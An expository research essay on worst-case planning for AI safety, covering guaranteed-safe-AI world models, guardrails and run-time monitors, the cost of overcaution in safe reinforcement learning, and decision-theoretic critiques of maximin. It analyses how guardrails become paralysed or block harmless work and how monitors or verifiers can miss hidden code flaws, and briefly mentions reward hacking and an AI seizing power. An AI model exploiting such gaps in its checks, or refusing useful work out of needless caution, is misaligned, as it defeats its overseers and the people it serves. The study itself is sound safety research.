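One response is to use a prior so broad that almost nothing is missing. The Solomonoff prior covers every computable world and gives a program of k bits a probability of roughly 2⁻ᵏ. Even if the true world isn't in the set, the planner's total prediction error is bounded relative to that of any hypothesis in the set. Its cumulative log loss, the sum of −ln(probability) over everything it observes, exceeds the hypothesis's by at most ln(1/p), where p is that hypothesis's prior probability. For a program of 1,000 bits, this bound is about 693.

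That protects the accuracy of predictions about what the planner actually observes, but it doesn't ensure good actions. Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI plans with such a prior, and the existing proofs that it acts well still assume realizability. A prior this broad can also give the true world very little probability. If that world takes 1,000 bits to describe, its prior probability is about 10⁻³⁰¹, and the bound on harm applies only if α is smaller still.

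Even this prior omits worlds that contain the agent itself. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, explain that AIXI's actions are harder to compute than anything in the worlds it considers. They also study a version that predicts its own actions, and prove that it can fail to learn a world that returns each action as the reward. The proof assumes that an adversary picks the actions, and Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether the agent would pick such a sequence itself. A standard adjustment to the probabilities fixes the problem for deterministic worlds.

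Adding hypotheses can also change the answer unexpectedly. Owhadi and colleagues prove that, when outcomes are continuous and the measurements fine enough, a tiny change to a model and its prior can produce almost any conclusion from the same data. They find that Bayesian methods are robust when the number of possible outcomes is finite.

Partial hypotheses, like those of robust bandits, make it easier for the set to cover the true world because they leave much of the world unspecified. One of them must still be true, but designers have a better chance of including a true partial hypothesis than a correct description of the whole world. Bengio and colleagues list bounds based on partial theories as an open problem, and hope that these could remove the need for one theory that is right about everything.

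Another response is to overapproximate deliberately, as Dalrymple and colleagues ask. If a robot takes 2 to 3 meters to stop, a model that allows 1 to 5 meters is imprecise but sound, because it includes every real outcome.

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks world models on a scale from 0 to 5 by how much safety each would provide if it worked. A learned simulator that nobody can interpret is at Level 1, and a model with a proof that it soundly simplifies the laws of physics is at Level 4. Level 5 has no world model, because the safety specification must hold in every possible world. This avoids the risk that the true world is outside the set, but few kinds of harm can be defined without facts about the world. For example, a perfect model of physics wouldn't be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, since that also depends on facts about human cells.

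A run-time monitor can also check for model error by comparing observations with the model's predictions, and switch to a simpler, more cautious controller when they don't match. If 3,000 test trips produce no observation that is impossible under the model, we can be 95 percent confident that such observations occur on fewer than one in 1,000 similar trips. But this bound doesn't cover the very different kinds of trips that the planner may later choose, and the monitor may detect an error too late to prevent a collision.

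Some designs therefore check each action in advance and allow it only if the cautious controller could still bring the system back to safety. These designs need a model that is accurate for only a few steps ahead, which is easier to get than one that is accurate far into the future. The model must still be right about which situations the controller can recover from.

### Can guaranteed safe AI get its world model?

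Critics of guaranteed safe AI doubt that anyone can build a model that is both sound and useful outside closed, well-understood domains. They ask how a designer would write a conservative model of human psychology that could show an AI won't manipulate people. They also argue that the model would have to be almost as capable as the AI it checks. To approve computer code, for example, it would have to recognize hidden security flaws. A cautious model without this ability would have to reject safe code along with dangerous code.

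Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model. First, a world model can include its own uncertainty, so a less reliable model will give a weaker guarantee. Second, an AI that could reliably carry out a complicated plan to seize power would need accurate predictions, which suggests that accurate enough models are possible. Third, every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

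The second reply is the weakest because an AI needs to predict the results of only one harmful plan, whereas a verifier has to cover every plan the AI might choose. The AI's predictions might also come from a network that nobody can inspect. The third reply is right that other approaches can fail in the same way, but making an assumption explicit mainly lets outsiders examine it, and the assumption can still be false.

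Run-time monitoring is useful even when the guarantee is real, because the guarantee holds only if the model is sound, and a monitor can reveal when it isn't. Some critics overlook this condition when they argue that a real guarantee would make monitoring pointless.

Defenders also limit their claims to areas with solid science and little chaos, such as electrical grids and supply chains. They concede that the approach is a poor fit for chatbots because natural language is too open-ended. In the areas where the approach does fit, they argue, a model can leave out most of the world. For instance, a proof that a cryptographic protocol is secure doesn't need a model of the people who use it.

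They apply the same reasoning to biology. A model could show that a virus can't infect people, they argue, without simulating a whole human body. It could check each of the virus's proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells, and approve the virus only if no pair would let it enter. Such a check is still far beyond current methods, and it would also reject some useful gene therapies, which have to enter cells to work.

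## Overcaution, paralysis and unsafe inaction

Adding models to the set makes it less likely that the true world is missing, but each added model may also cause the planner to reject a useful action. In the earlier example, the planner chose Action A, which was worth 5 in all three models. The table shows what happens to that choice when the example changes.

| Change | Worst case of A | Worst case of B | Worst case of doing nothing | Choice |
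|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | −20 | 0 | A |
| Add a far-fetched Model 4, in which A is worth −30 | −30 | −20 | 0 | Do nothing |
| Add three models, each giving −100 for a different option | −100 | −100 | −100 | No preference |
| Add Model 4, and suppose doing nothing is really worth −50 | −30 | −20 | 0, according to the models | Do nothing |

Adding Model 4 makes the planner overcautious. If that model has a probability of one in a million, the planner loses about 5 on average by refusing A and gains almost no protection.

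Worst-case planning leads to paralysis when every option is disastrous in some model. The rule can't rank the three options, even though A is good in every plausible model. If the other options keep their values from Model 1, choosing at random raises the worst-case expected value to about −30, but only by spreading the risk.

Unsafe inaction occurs when stopping does harm that the planner doesn't count. A car that stops in fast traffic may cause a crash, and a patient on a ventilator can die if the ventilator's controller stops acting. The worst-case rule has no built-in preference for inaction, so if the models assigned doing nothing its real value of −50, the planner would choose B.

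Guardrails are more prone to this failure because many of them only decide whether to allow a proposed action. In the exploding-bandit tests, the episode ended when the guardrail rejected every arm, and only future reward was lost. In other settings, even a short delay can be harmful. In tests by Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) on *RobustRLlib*, a benchmark for robust reinforcement learning, delays reduced a simulated one-legged robot's score by about two-thirds, because the robot falls when corrections come late. A slow safety check could delay corrections in the same way.

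### Why a larger set promises less

Suppose the set U′ contains every model in U and some others. For any policy π,

min over P in U′ of R(π, P) ≤ min over P in U of R(π, P)

because the larger set offers the adversary more choices. This holds for every policy, so the best guarantee over U′ can't be higher than the best guarantee over U. The *actual* value can still go up, as in the earlier case where the missing fourth world was the true one.

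*Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) bounds how far the guaranteed reward can fall when the planner maximizes its average reward per step. With a radius of σ, the best worst-case average is at most σH₀ below the nominal optimum, where H₀ is a constant that depends on the problem. If H₀ is 20 and σ is 0.01, the difference is at most 0.2 per step. At least one policy that is optimal for the nominal model also stays within this bound in its worst case. So if a designer can tolerate a loss of 0.2, that policy is already robust enough, and the bound guarantees that caution causes only a small loss in cases where caution is hardly needed.

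### A theory against every action

A rich class of theories makes overcaution hard to avoid, because some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions. Bengio and colleagues list this as an open problem for their guardrail.

Such theories are easy to construct. For example, someone could take a theory that fits the data and add a rule that a certain bridge will collapse when the robot crosses it for the 10,000th time. After 9,999 safe crossings, both theories fit the data equally well. If the rule takes 14 bits to describe and each bit halves a theory's probability, the altered theory is about 1/16,000 as probable as the original. If the original has a posterior probability of 0.9, a credible-set guardrail with α = 0.00005 still keeps the altered theory and therefore blocks the next crossing.

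If the robot crosses anyway, it refutes that theory but not a similar one about the 20,000th crossing. Another simple theory could predict that every action will be disastrous from noon tomorrow, and the guardrail would then block everything.

In an online discussion of the proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues, a critic asked, "If we're conservative over a million models, how will we ever do anything?" A defender replied that very different theories can agree on what matters. For example, a randomly chosen building almost certainly has a door, even though no single floor plan is likely. This reply works well for a planner that averages over theories, but less well for a worst-case planner, because one credible theory without a door is enough to change the plan.

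### What caution has cost in tests

Most of the recent evidence comes from safe reinforcement learning, where an agent maximizes reward while keeping a separate safety cost below a limit. These agents usually have no uncertainty set, so the results show the effects of strict safety limits rather than worst-case planning.

Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, set the limit to zero and compared their method with ten others on simulated robots. The table gives average returns, counting unsafe runs as 0, and the share of runs without a violation.

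| Task | SB-TRPO | CPO | C-TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper Velocity | 860 (100% safe) | 880 (100%) | 4.2 (100%) |
| Car Circle | 7.5 (99%) | 0.96 (99%) | 0.54 (97%) |
| Point Goal | 1.6 (68%) | −1.3 (86%) | −2.2 (88%) |
| Car Goal | 1.4 (66%) | −0.73 (82%) | −1.9 (89%) |

On the first two tasks, the methods were about equally safe but had very different returns, so safety didn't require the low returns. On the two Goal tasks, the safer methods had negative returns, which may reflect a real trade-off between safety and return.

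When CPO and C-TRPO exceed the safety cost limit, they switch to a recovery phase that reduces the cost without regard to reward. Wagner and colleagues give an example in which the agent can reach the reward only through a state where one action is harmful and another is safe. The quickest way to reduce harm is to avoid that state, so the agent never learns to pass through it safely. SB-TRPO requires each update to make only 75 percent of the achievable cost reduction, so the agent can still learn the safe action.

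An agent can also lose reward by misjudging the cost limit. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) reports tests with a limit of 20. On one navigation task, a method called RLSF had a return of 5.8 at a cost of only 8.2. A method given the true costs had a return of 23.5 at a cost of 20.7, and another that inferred them had a return of 23.4 at a cost of 18.5. On two other tasks, the limit left every method with a return near zero, including the one given the true costs.

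The most cautious agent may fail the task. In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026), a method called VICRL had a safety cost of 35 on one task, half that of another method, SafeQIL, but it also had a much lower return (−14.1 versus −3.8).

Robust training doesn't always reduce performance, however. Chen, Hu and colleagues compared 14 robust algorithms with 6 standard ones under 220 kinds of disturbance. The robust group scored higher on average at every level of disturbance, by 10.3 points at the mildest and 5.1 at the strongest, on a scale where 0 and 100 are fixed reference returns. In a drawer-opening task, a method that penalizes disagreement about safety among randomized simulators matched the 99.6 percent performance of ordinary domain randomization. It also stayed within its safety budget in 84 percent of runs, while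 ordinary randomization did so in none.

Every test in these comparisons included a disturbance, which favors robust methods. Their advantage can depend on the size of the disturbance. In a small simulated problem in *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction* (2025), all the robust policies beat the ordinary one when the disturbance exceeded 0.6 on the test's scale, but not all of them did when it was smaller.

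Cohen and Hutter cite a 2003 study by Gaskett, which found that a more extreme form of pessimism, maximizing the worst possible return, did more harm than good. Such an agent plans for bad luck as well as errors in its model, so even a small, well-understood risk can rule out an action.

### Code with a hidden flaw

Critics of guaranteed safe AI argue that caution adds little unless the model can already recognize danger. Their example is code with hidden security flaws, known as zero-days.

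Suppose 10 of 1,000 programs contain such a flaw and the model can't distinguish them from the rest. It gives every program a 1 percent chance of being dangerous, or at most 5 percent under its most pessimistic assumptions. If the limit is 2 percent, a guardrail that uses the average approves all 1,000 programs, including the 10 dangerous ones, and a pessimistic guardrail rejects all 1,000, including the 990 safe ones. No other limit would separate the safe programs from the dangerous ones, because they all get the same estimates. Separating them takes better detection, not more pessimism. If the model detected 9 of the 10 flaws and wrongly flagged 50 safe programs, rejecting the flagged programs would leave 940 safe ones and one dangerous one.

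Defenders reply that the guardrail can check each action instead of proving that a program has no flaws. It can reject any action outside a small set of well-understood operations, since such an action might exploit a flaw. An AI trained under such a guardrail would learn to prefer simple actions that are easy to verify. This is a sensible use of caution, but nobody knows how much useful work those operations would allow. The critics also dispute the argument that a model can leave out most of the world. They say that the variables in the safety specification can depend on almost anything else, so predicting them may be as hard as predicting everything.

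AI has since become much better at finding software flaws. Schneier on Security's *LLMs are Getting a Lot Better and Faster at Finding and Exploiting Zero-Days* (2026) relays a report that Claude Opus 4.6 found serious vulnerabilities without specialized tools, by reasoning about code as a human researcher would. According to LWN's *Firefox*, version 150 of the browser fixed 271 vulnerabilities found by Claude Mythos Preview, and Firefox's developers knew of no kind of flaw that people could find but the model couldn't.

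A guardrail with this ability could approve much more code. But the ability comes from a highly capable general model, which supports the critics' view that the checker needs to be nearly as capable as the AI it checks. Finding 271 flaws also doesn't prove that none remain, which a guarantee would require.

### Breaking ties

When several policies share the best worst case, a planner can choose among them without weakening its guarantee. Abate, Badings and colleagues (2025), in *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, give an example with two actions that lead to a rewarding state with probabilities ξ and 2ξ, where ξ can be anything from 0 to 0.5. If ξ is 0, neither action reaches that state, so every policy has a worst case of 0 and the maximin rule ranks them equally. But the second action is better for every other ξ. With ξ = 0.25 and a discount factor of 0.9, always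 choosing the second action is worth 4.5, compared with 2.9 for the first.

Their method picks a policy that has the best worst case and that no other policy dominates. One policy dominates another if it does at least as well in every model and better in at least one. The method takes only slightly longer than ordinary robust planning, but it can't break every tie. If the three-model example had a fourth model that gave every option −100, A would dominate doing nothing, but neither A nor B would dominate the other.

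### Changing the rule

Other remedies replace the maximin rule. The next table shows the best option under several rules before and after adding Model 4, in which B is worth −15 and doing nothing is worth 0. The table excludes randomized choices.

| The planner picks the option with | Without Model 4 | If A is worth −1 in Model 4 | If A is worth −30 in Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The highest worst case | A | Nothing | Nothing |
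| The highest worst case relative to doing nothing | A | Nothing | Nothing |
| The smallest worst-case regret | A | A | Nothing |
| The highest average, if its worst case is at least −10 | A | A | Nothing |
| The highest score from 90% average and 10% worst case | A | A | B |
| The highest average over the worst 10% of cases | A | A | A |

Comparing each option with a known-safe baseline, as ARMOR does with its reference policy, prevents paralysis because the planner can always fall back on the baseline. A disaster that happens whatever the planner does also cancels out of the comparison. But the planner gives up a real improvement if even one model predicts that it would do worse than the baseline. If the baseline is inaction, the planner is as overcautious as it would be without the comparison, and the baseline isn't safe if stopping is harmful.

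Regret is the difference between an option's value and the best value available in the same model. The largest regret is 4 for A and 9 for doing nothing, both in Model 1. A loss of 1 in a far-fetched model is therefore too small to rule out A, but a loss of more than 9 would rule it out. A model in which disaster is unavoidable has no effect on the choice, because every option has zero regret in it. The drawbacks are that the planner no longer maximizes its guaranteed value and has to work out the best policy for each model separately.

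A planner that averages over the worst 10 percent of cases almost ignores Model 4. At a probability of one in a million, Model 4 lowers A's score by only 0.00035. This averaging prevents overcaution about very unlikely models, but it requires trustworthy probabilities. If Model 4 turns out to be true, the planner loses 30.

Mixing the average with the worst case can make the planner choose a riskier option because of a model that is almost certainly false. When A is worth −30 in Model 4, its mixed score drops from 5 to 1.5, while B's stays at 3.2. The planner then switches to B, even though B is much riskier than A in the plausible models.

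Requiring a minimum worst-case return, or floor, avoids that switch, at least when the floor is −10. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) uses such a floor for agents whose observations an attacker can alter, rather than for sets of world models. Its training method puts more weight on robustness when the estimated worst-case return is below the floor and less when it is above, so the designer chooses a minimum acceptable return instead of a weight. The planner may still accept a lower worst-case return in exchange for a higher average, as long as the worst case stays above the floor. If no policy reaches the floor, the rule doesn't determine which one to choose.

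### Mentors and fallback actions

Cohen and Hutter's agent escapes paralysis by letting its mentor act, and they prove that paralysis will occur only a finite number of times. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a mentor could also make a guardrail less overcautious by demonstrating harmless actions, since each demonstration would rule out the theories that predicted the action would cause harm.

This remedy limits what the agent can do. Cohen and Hutter prove that as β approaches 1, so does the probability that the agent only takes actions its mentor might take, provided its models can represent which actions the mentor would never take. The agent can still beat its mentor by choosing the mentor's better actions more often, but a very pessimistic agent probably won't discover a new kind of action. The mentor must also be trustworthy and respond quickly enough, which a doctor couldn't do if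 asked to choose every breath for a patient on a ventilator.

For systems that can't wait, designers can prepare and verify a fallback action in advance, so that the guardrail uses it instead of doing nothing when it rejects an action. A car could pull onto the shoulder instead of stopping in its lane, and a ventilator could switch to a fixed breathing rate and sound an alarm.

Such a fallback needs the same advance checks as the cautious controllers described earlier. On a long bridge without a shoulder, for example, the car may have no safe place to stop, so the check must happen before it drives onto the bridge. Wagner and colleagues note that shields, which block or replace unsafe actions at run time, typically need an accurate model of the system and can take a lot of computation to run.

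## Whether maximizing the worst case is rational

Better fallbacks and tie-breaking rules can reduce the drawbacks of worst-case planning, but many decision theorists object to the rule itself. In the standard theory, which the statistician Leonard Savage set out in 1954, a rational agent acts as if it assigned a single probability to each event and maximized its expected utility. A worst-case planner doesn't act this way, and in some situations most people don't either.

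### Ellsberg's urn

Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) describes an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball, and each of four bets pays $100 if the ball is one of the colors that bet covers.

| Bet | Pays on | Lowest expected payment | Highest expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Red | $33 | $33 |
| II | Black | $0 | $67 |
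| III | Red or yellow | $33 | $100 |
| IV | Black or yellow | $67 | $67 |

People often prefer a bet on red (I) to a bet on black (II), but prefer a bet on black or yellow (IV) to a bet on red or yellow (III). No single assignment of probabilities to the colors can explain both choices. Preferring I to II implies that red is more likely than black. Adding the probability of yellow to each makes "red or yellow" more likely than "black or yellow", so people should also prefer III to IV.

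The two choices violate Savage's sure-thing principle, which requires an agent to ignore any outcome on which both options pay the same. Bets I and II both pay nothing on yellow, bets III and IV both pay $100 on it, and the two pairs are otherwise identical.

Maximizing the lowest expected payment gives exactly the common choices. Comparing the worst *outcomes* wouldn't distinguish the four bets, because any of them might pay nothing. Ellsberg reports that many thoughtful people, including Savage himself, stood by their choices after studying the axioms. This shows that the choices aren't just careless mistakes, but it doesn't prove that they are rational.

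Ellsberg didn't recommend pure maximin, which he thought ignored useful evidence about probabilities. He proposed the score

ρ · (expected value under the best estimate) + (1 − ρ) · (lowest expected value)

where ρ measures the agent's confidence in its estimate. Suppose ρ is ¼, the best estimate is 30 black balls, and someone removes red balls one at a time. The agent prefers red to black until fewer than 8 red balls remain. A pure maximin agent would still prefer red if there were only one.

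Ellsberg's score is also a worst case, but over a smaller set. With ρ = ¼ and all 90 balls in the urn, the probability of black ranges from 1/12 to 7/12 instead of from 0 to 2/3. Quaeghebeur's lecture slides *Imprecise probability foundations* (2026) use a similar formula, in which ρ is n/(n + s) for n real observations and s imaginary ones of unknown color. With s = 2, ρ is 0.71 after five draws and 0.98 after 98, so the worst case gets less weight as data accumulate.

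### The axiom that gives way

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, worked out which preferences the worst-case rule can represent. They published the result in 1989. Apart from a technical condition that rules out indifference between all options, their axioms are:

- **Order.** The agent can compare any two options, and its preferences are transitive.
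- **Continuity.** If f is better than g and g is better than h, some mixture of f and h is better than g, and another is worse.
- **Monotonicity.** An option that is at least as good in every state of the world is at least as good overall.
- **Certainty independence.** Mixing two options with the same constant option, whose payoff doesn't depend on the state of the world, never changes their order.
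- **Uncertainty aversion.** If two options are equally good, a random mixture of them is at least as good as either.

Expected utility theory has a stronger version of the fourth axiom, in which the agent can mix the two options with *any* third option. The urn shows why Gilboa and Schmeidler weakened it. A bet on black and a bet on yellow both have a lowest expected payment of $0. If we mix each equally with a bet on yellow, the first becomes a coin toss between black and yellow, which wins a third of the time whatever is in the urn, while the second is still a bet on yellow. The full independence axiom would require an agent who is indifferent between the original bets to be indifferent between these mixtures too, even though the first is a hedge. The weaker axiom only covers mixing with a constant, which can't create a hedge.

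Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that an agent satisfies their axioms exactly when it maximizes the lowest expected utility over some closed, convex set of probability distributions. The worst-case rule is therefore a consistent way to choose, but the axioms don't specify which distributions belong in the set, so an agent can satisfy all of them even if its set excludes the true distribution.

### A single remote possibility

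John Harsanyi argued in 1975 that maximin makes a choice depend entirely on one unlikely outcome. In his example, someone in New York can keep a dull job there or fly to Chicago for a much better one. The plane might crash, so a person who compares only the worst outcomes must stay in New York.

Maxmin expected utility doesn't lead to this result, because it still uses probabilities within each model. Suppose the job in Chicago is worth 10, the job in New York is worth 2 and death is worth −1,000,000. If every model in the set puts the chance of a crash at one in a million or less, flying to Chicago has a worst-case value of about 9, which is still better than the job in New York. The agent can also leave models that it considers absurd out of the set.

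This is a good reply to Harsanyi's example, but a single pessimistic model in the set can still determine the choice, as Model 3 did with Actions A and B. The agent therefore has to judge which models are plausible enough to include.

### News that makes beliefs vaguer

Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman studied another oddity, called dilation, in 1993. Suppose someone tosses two coins and hides the results. One is fair, and the other's chance of heads, p, is known only to lie between 0.1 and 0.9. An agent may bet on the fair coin, winning $12 on heads and losing $10 on tails. The bet is worth $1 on average, whatever p is.

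Before the agent decides, it hears whether the two coins landed the same way. If they did, Bayes' rule gives

P(fair coin is heads | same) = ½p / [½p + ½(1 − p)] = p

If they didn't, the probability is 1 − p. Either way, the probability widens from exactly 0.5 to a range from 0.1 to 0.9. The worst-case value of the bet drops to 0.1 · 12 − 0.9 · 10 = −$7.80, so the agent declines it. The agent knows in advance that it will decline the bet, whatever it hears.

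Defenders of sets of probabilities reply that the vagueness is appropriate, because once the agent knows that the coins match, a bet on the fair coin becomes a bet on the other coin, about which it knows very little. That seems right about what the agent should believe. But the agent still ends up with nothing, when a policy of always taking the bet was worth $1 in every model.

### Broken plans and unwanted news

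In *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) consider such losses a reason to reject Ellsberg's choices as irrational. Their examples use a similar urn, so we can restate them using the bets above.

Suppose a yellow ball pays $100 whatever the agent bets. The agent will be told whether the ball is yellow and, if it isn't, must bet on red or black. Planning to choose black amounts to Bet IV, which guarantees an average of $67, while planning to choose red amounts to Bet III, which guarantees an average of only $33. So the agent plans to choose black.

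The agent then learns that the ball isn't yellow and updates each distribution in its set separately. The probability of red now ranges from 1/3 to 1, and the probability of black from 0 to 2/3. Betting on red now has the better worst case, so the agent abandons its plan and ends up with Bet III.

An agent that doesn't foresee this can lose money for certain. It would pay a small fee for the chance to carry out the plan and then end up with Bet III, even if it could have had Bet III for free. An agent that does foresee it would pay up to $33 *not* to hear whether the ball is yellow. Al-Najjar and Weinstein argue that both kinds of agent should be embarrassed.

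In a 2009 reply, *Two out of three ain't bad*, Siniscalchi agrees about the first kind of agent but defends the second. An agent that refuses the news learns less and keeps itself from changing its plan later. If it could commit to a plan and still receive the news, the news could never hurt it, because the agent could plan to ignore it.

Siniscalchi changes the example to separate the value of information from the effect of being unable to commit. Without the news, the agent must now choose between Bet III and a bet on black alone, so the most it can guarantee is $33. With the news and a binding plan, it can choose Bet IV and guarantee $67. With the news but no binding plan, it switches to red and again gets only $33. The news therefore adds about $33 if the agent can commit, and the agent loses all of that gain if it can't.

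Al-Najjar and Weinstein don't accept that commitment has a proper role here. They argue that a smoker who throws away cigarettes can't reason the craving away, but an agent can change how it handles uncertainty. Siniscalchi answers that an agent who has thought it over and kept its preferences has no reason to be ashamed. This part of the dispute is about what "rational" means. Neither side denies that the agent loses $33 of its guarantee without a binding plan.

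### Three ways to keep a plan

Siniscalchi's title refers to a trade-off in which a theory can fully achieve any two of three goals, but not all three. The goals are to allow every kind of aversion to ambiguity (economists' term for uncertainty about probabilities), to make choices depend only on what can still happen, and to ensure that agents keep their plans. *Relative Maximum Likelihood Updating of Ambiguous Beliefs* (2019) gives up the third, noting that people in experiments often abandon their plans too.

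Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider restricted the set of distributions instead. They proved that a maxmin agent keeps its plans if and only if its set is rectangular, as *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (2020) explains. Rectangularity, which makes robust planning fast, here means that if the agent combines the probability of an event from one distribution in the set with the probabilities given that event from another, the result is also in the set.

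The urn's set fails this test. One possible urn has no black balls, so "not yellow" has a probability of 1/3. Another has no yellow balls, so red has a probability of 1/3 given "not yellow". Combining the two gives red a probability of 1/9, although its known probability is 1/3. If the agent adds all such combinations to its set, Bet IV's guarantee falls from $67 to $0, while Bet III's stays at $33. The agent is then consistent, but only because it plans from the beginning to make the worse choice, red, and does so.

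Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff keep the original set and change the updating rule. After the news, their agent discards whichever distributions would make it break its plan. In the example, it drops every urn with fewer than 15 black balls. Black and red then each have a probability between 1/3 and 2/3, so the agent has no reason to switch.

The difficulty is that the same news can lead to different beliefs. If yellow had paid nothing, the agent would have planned to choose red and wouldn't have discarded any urns. Al-Najjar and Weinstein compare this to letting sunk costs affect a decision. Siniscalchi shares their unease, because ambiguity is supposed to reflect what the agent knows, but here it also depends on a prize that the agent can no longer win. The infra-Bayesian update also takes the lost prize into account, but does so openly by adding a number to each model's score.

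### Turning down a sure gain

Adam Elga argued in 2010 that rational agents need exact probabilities. In his example, someone offers an agent two bets in a row on an uncertain claim. Bet A loses $10 if the claim is true and wins $15 if it is false. Bet B wins $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false. Taking both guarantees a $5 gain.

If the agent's probabilities for the claim range from 0.1 to 0.8, the worst-case value is −$5 for A and −$7.50 for B. An agent that judges each bet alone rejects both. An agent with a single probability never rejects both, because the two expected values always add up to $5, so at least one is positive. It may still miss the sure $5 from taking both. If its probability is 0.2, it takes only A and loses $10 if the claim is true.

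Elga's agent knows that both offers are coming, so a maximin agent in its position can plan ahead. Once it holds A, accepting B raises its worst case from −$5 to $5. It can therefore count on accepting B, so it takes A. The objection succeeds against an agent that doesn't see the second offer coming or that evaluates each choice in isolation.

### Rival rules

Several other rules allow for ambiguity without looking only at the worst case. In the table, the delivery robot again faces a dry, wet or icy floor. Fast driving is worth 12, 9 and −6 on these floors, moderate driving 8, 5 and 1, and careful driving 3, 3 and 2. The rules that need weights treat the floors as equally likely.

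| Rule | Score | Fast | Moderate | Careful | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Average value | 5.0 | 4.7 | 2.7 | Fast |
| Maximin | Lowest value | −6.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | Careful |
| Hurwicz | 0.7 · lowest + 0.3 · highest | −0.6 | 3.1 | 2.3 | Moderate |
| Minimax regret | Largest shortfall from the best option on the same floor (lower is better) | 8.0 | 4.0 | 9.0 | Moderate |
| Smooth ambiguity aversion | φ⁻¹(average of φ(value)), with φ(x) = −exp(−x/10) | 1.7 | 4.3 | 2.7 | Moderate |
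| Penalized worst case | Minimum over Q of [average under Q + θ · KL(Q, P)], with θ = 1 | −4.9 | 2.1 | 2.5 | Careful |

The smooth rule, from Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji, uses a curved function φ to give a bad model more weight than an equally good one. In Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent's penalized rule, an adversary can replace the original probabilities P with any others, Q, but the penalty grows as Q moves further from P. With this φ, the smooth rule gives the same scores as the penalized rule with θ = 10. As θ approaches 0, the penalized rule approaches maximin.

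The penalized score also comes with a guarantee. Because it is a minimum over all Q, the true average is at least

score − θ · KL(truth, P)

If every floor turns out to be icy, the KL divergence is ln 3 = 1.1, so careful driving is worth at least 2.5 − 1.1 = 1.4; its actual value is 2. The guarantee weakens gradually as the truth moves away from P, instead of failing at the edge of a set. The designer still has to choose θ, and the bound does not cover outcomes to which P assigns zero probability.

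Minimax regret guarantees that the robot's choice is never more than 4 below the best option for the floor it is on. But adding an option nobody would choose can change the decision. Suppose the robot could also drive recklessly, for a value of 30 on a dry floor and −50 on the others. Moderate driving could then fall 22 short of the best option and fast driving only 18, so the robot switches from moderate to fast driving. The Hurwicz score doesn't guarantee anything, since part of it comes from the best case.

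Most of these alternatives still have the problem of broken plans. Al-Najjar and Weinstein cite a proof that any ambiguity-averse preference meeting some standard conditions amounts to maximizing a worst case with a penalty. For maximin, the penalty is zero for models inside the set and infinite for models outside it. They criticize this whole family of preferences, but not minimax regret.

### Maximin as a design choice

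A designer may use maximin for its guarantee without believing that an ideally rational agent would use maximin. It then matters little that maximin violates Savage's axioms, because the guaranteed value v* depends only on coverage, not on whether the planner's choices fit a single set of probabilities.

Harsanyi's objection is harder to answer for a designer who uses the set to guard against model error. Someone describing their own beliefs can leave out far-fetched models or shrink the set, as Ellsberg did, but if a designer does so, the set may no longer contain the true model. In the urn example with ρ = ¼, a bet on black scores $8, but it is worth nothing if the urn has no black balls.

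A planner that breaks its plan can lose the guarantee, because v* is the guaranteed value of one complete policy. If the planner computes this policy, observes something, updates each model separately and plans again, it may end up following a different policy. In the urn example, its guarantee then falls from $67 to $33, even though the true urn was in the set. The designer can avoid this by having the planner carry out the original policy, which already specifies what to do after each observation. This kind of commitment is easier to build into a machine than it is for a person to keep. The designer could instead use a rectangular set, which has a lower guarantee, or the infra-Bayesian update. Some guarantees don't depend on keeping a plan. For example, Cohen and Hutter's proof about unprecedented events relies on their agent replanning at every step.

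Elga's objection applies most clearly to guardrails that check one action at a time, because they could reject two actions that are each risky alone but safe together. Checking the two actions as a single plan would avoid this.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein think people make the choices Ellsberg described because they carry a habit of suspicion into experiments where nobody can manipulate the urn. The habit is sensible in ordinary life, where a person who offers a bet often knows or controls the odds. Siniscalchi doubts that a misapplied habit could explain results from so many different groups of subjects. Some suspicion of a planner's model is justified even without an opponent, however, because the search favors plans whose value the model overestimates. Smith and Winkler showed that a Bayesian with the right probabilities could correct for this without maximin, so the argument for maximin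 is strongest where nobody can supply those probabilities.

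## Errors in the model and gaps in the safety specification

Even where the case for maximin is strongest, maximin guarantees only a minimum value for the score that the designers wrote down. If that score leaves out a hazard, a planner can meet the guarantee and still cause the harm that was left out.

### A leak from a tank

Suppose a planner runs a chemical plant for one day. Running the tank at high pressure yields output worth 10, and running it at normal pressure yields output worth 6. At high pressure the tank has a 20 percent chance of leaking, and a leak does damage worth 50. At normal pressure it never leaks. The expected value of high pressure is therefore 10 − 0.2 · 50 = 0, so normal pressure is better.

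The planner can get this wrong in two ways. With a model error, the score subtracts the damage from leaks, but the nominal model wrongly predicts that the chemical will stay in the tank. With a specification gap, every model correctly predicts the 20 percent chance of a leak, but the score counts only output. The table shows the effect of enlarging the uncertainty set. Normal pressure always scores 6.

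| Leak chances allowed at high pressure | Worst case of high pressure if the score counts leaks | Choice | Worst case if the score omits leaks | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 only | 10 | High | 10 | High |
| 0 to 0.2 | 0 | Normal | 10 | High |
| 0 to 1 | −40 | Normal | 10 | High |

Coverage protects the planner from the model error but not from the specification gap. The planner earns its guaranteed score of 10, but the chemical still leaks one day in five. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) makes a similar point about safe reinforcement learning, where an agent can satisfy every safety constraint and still exploit a reward that misses the true objective.

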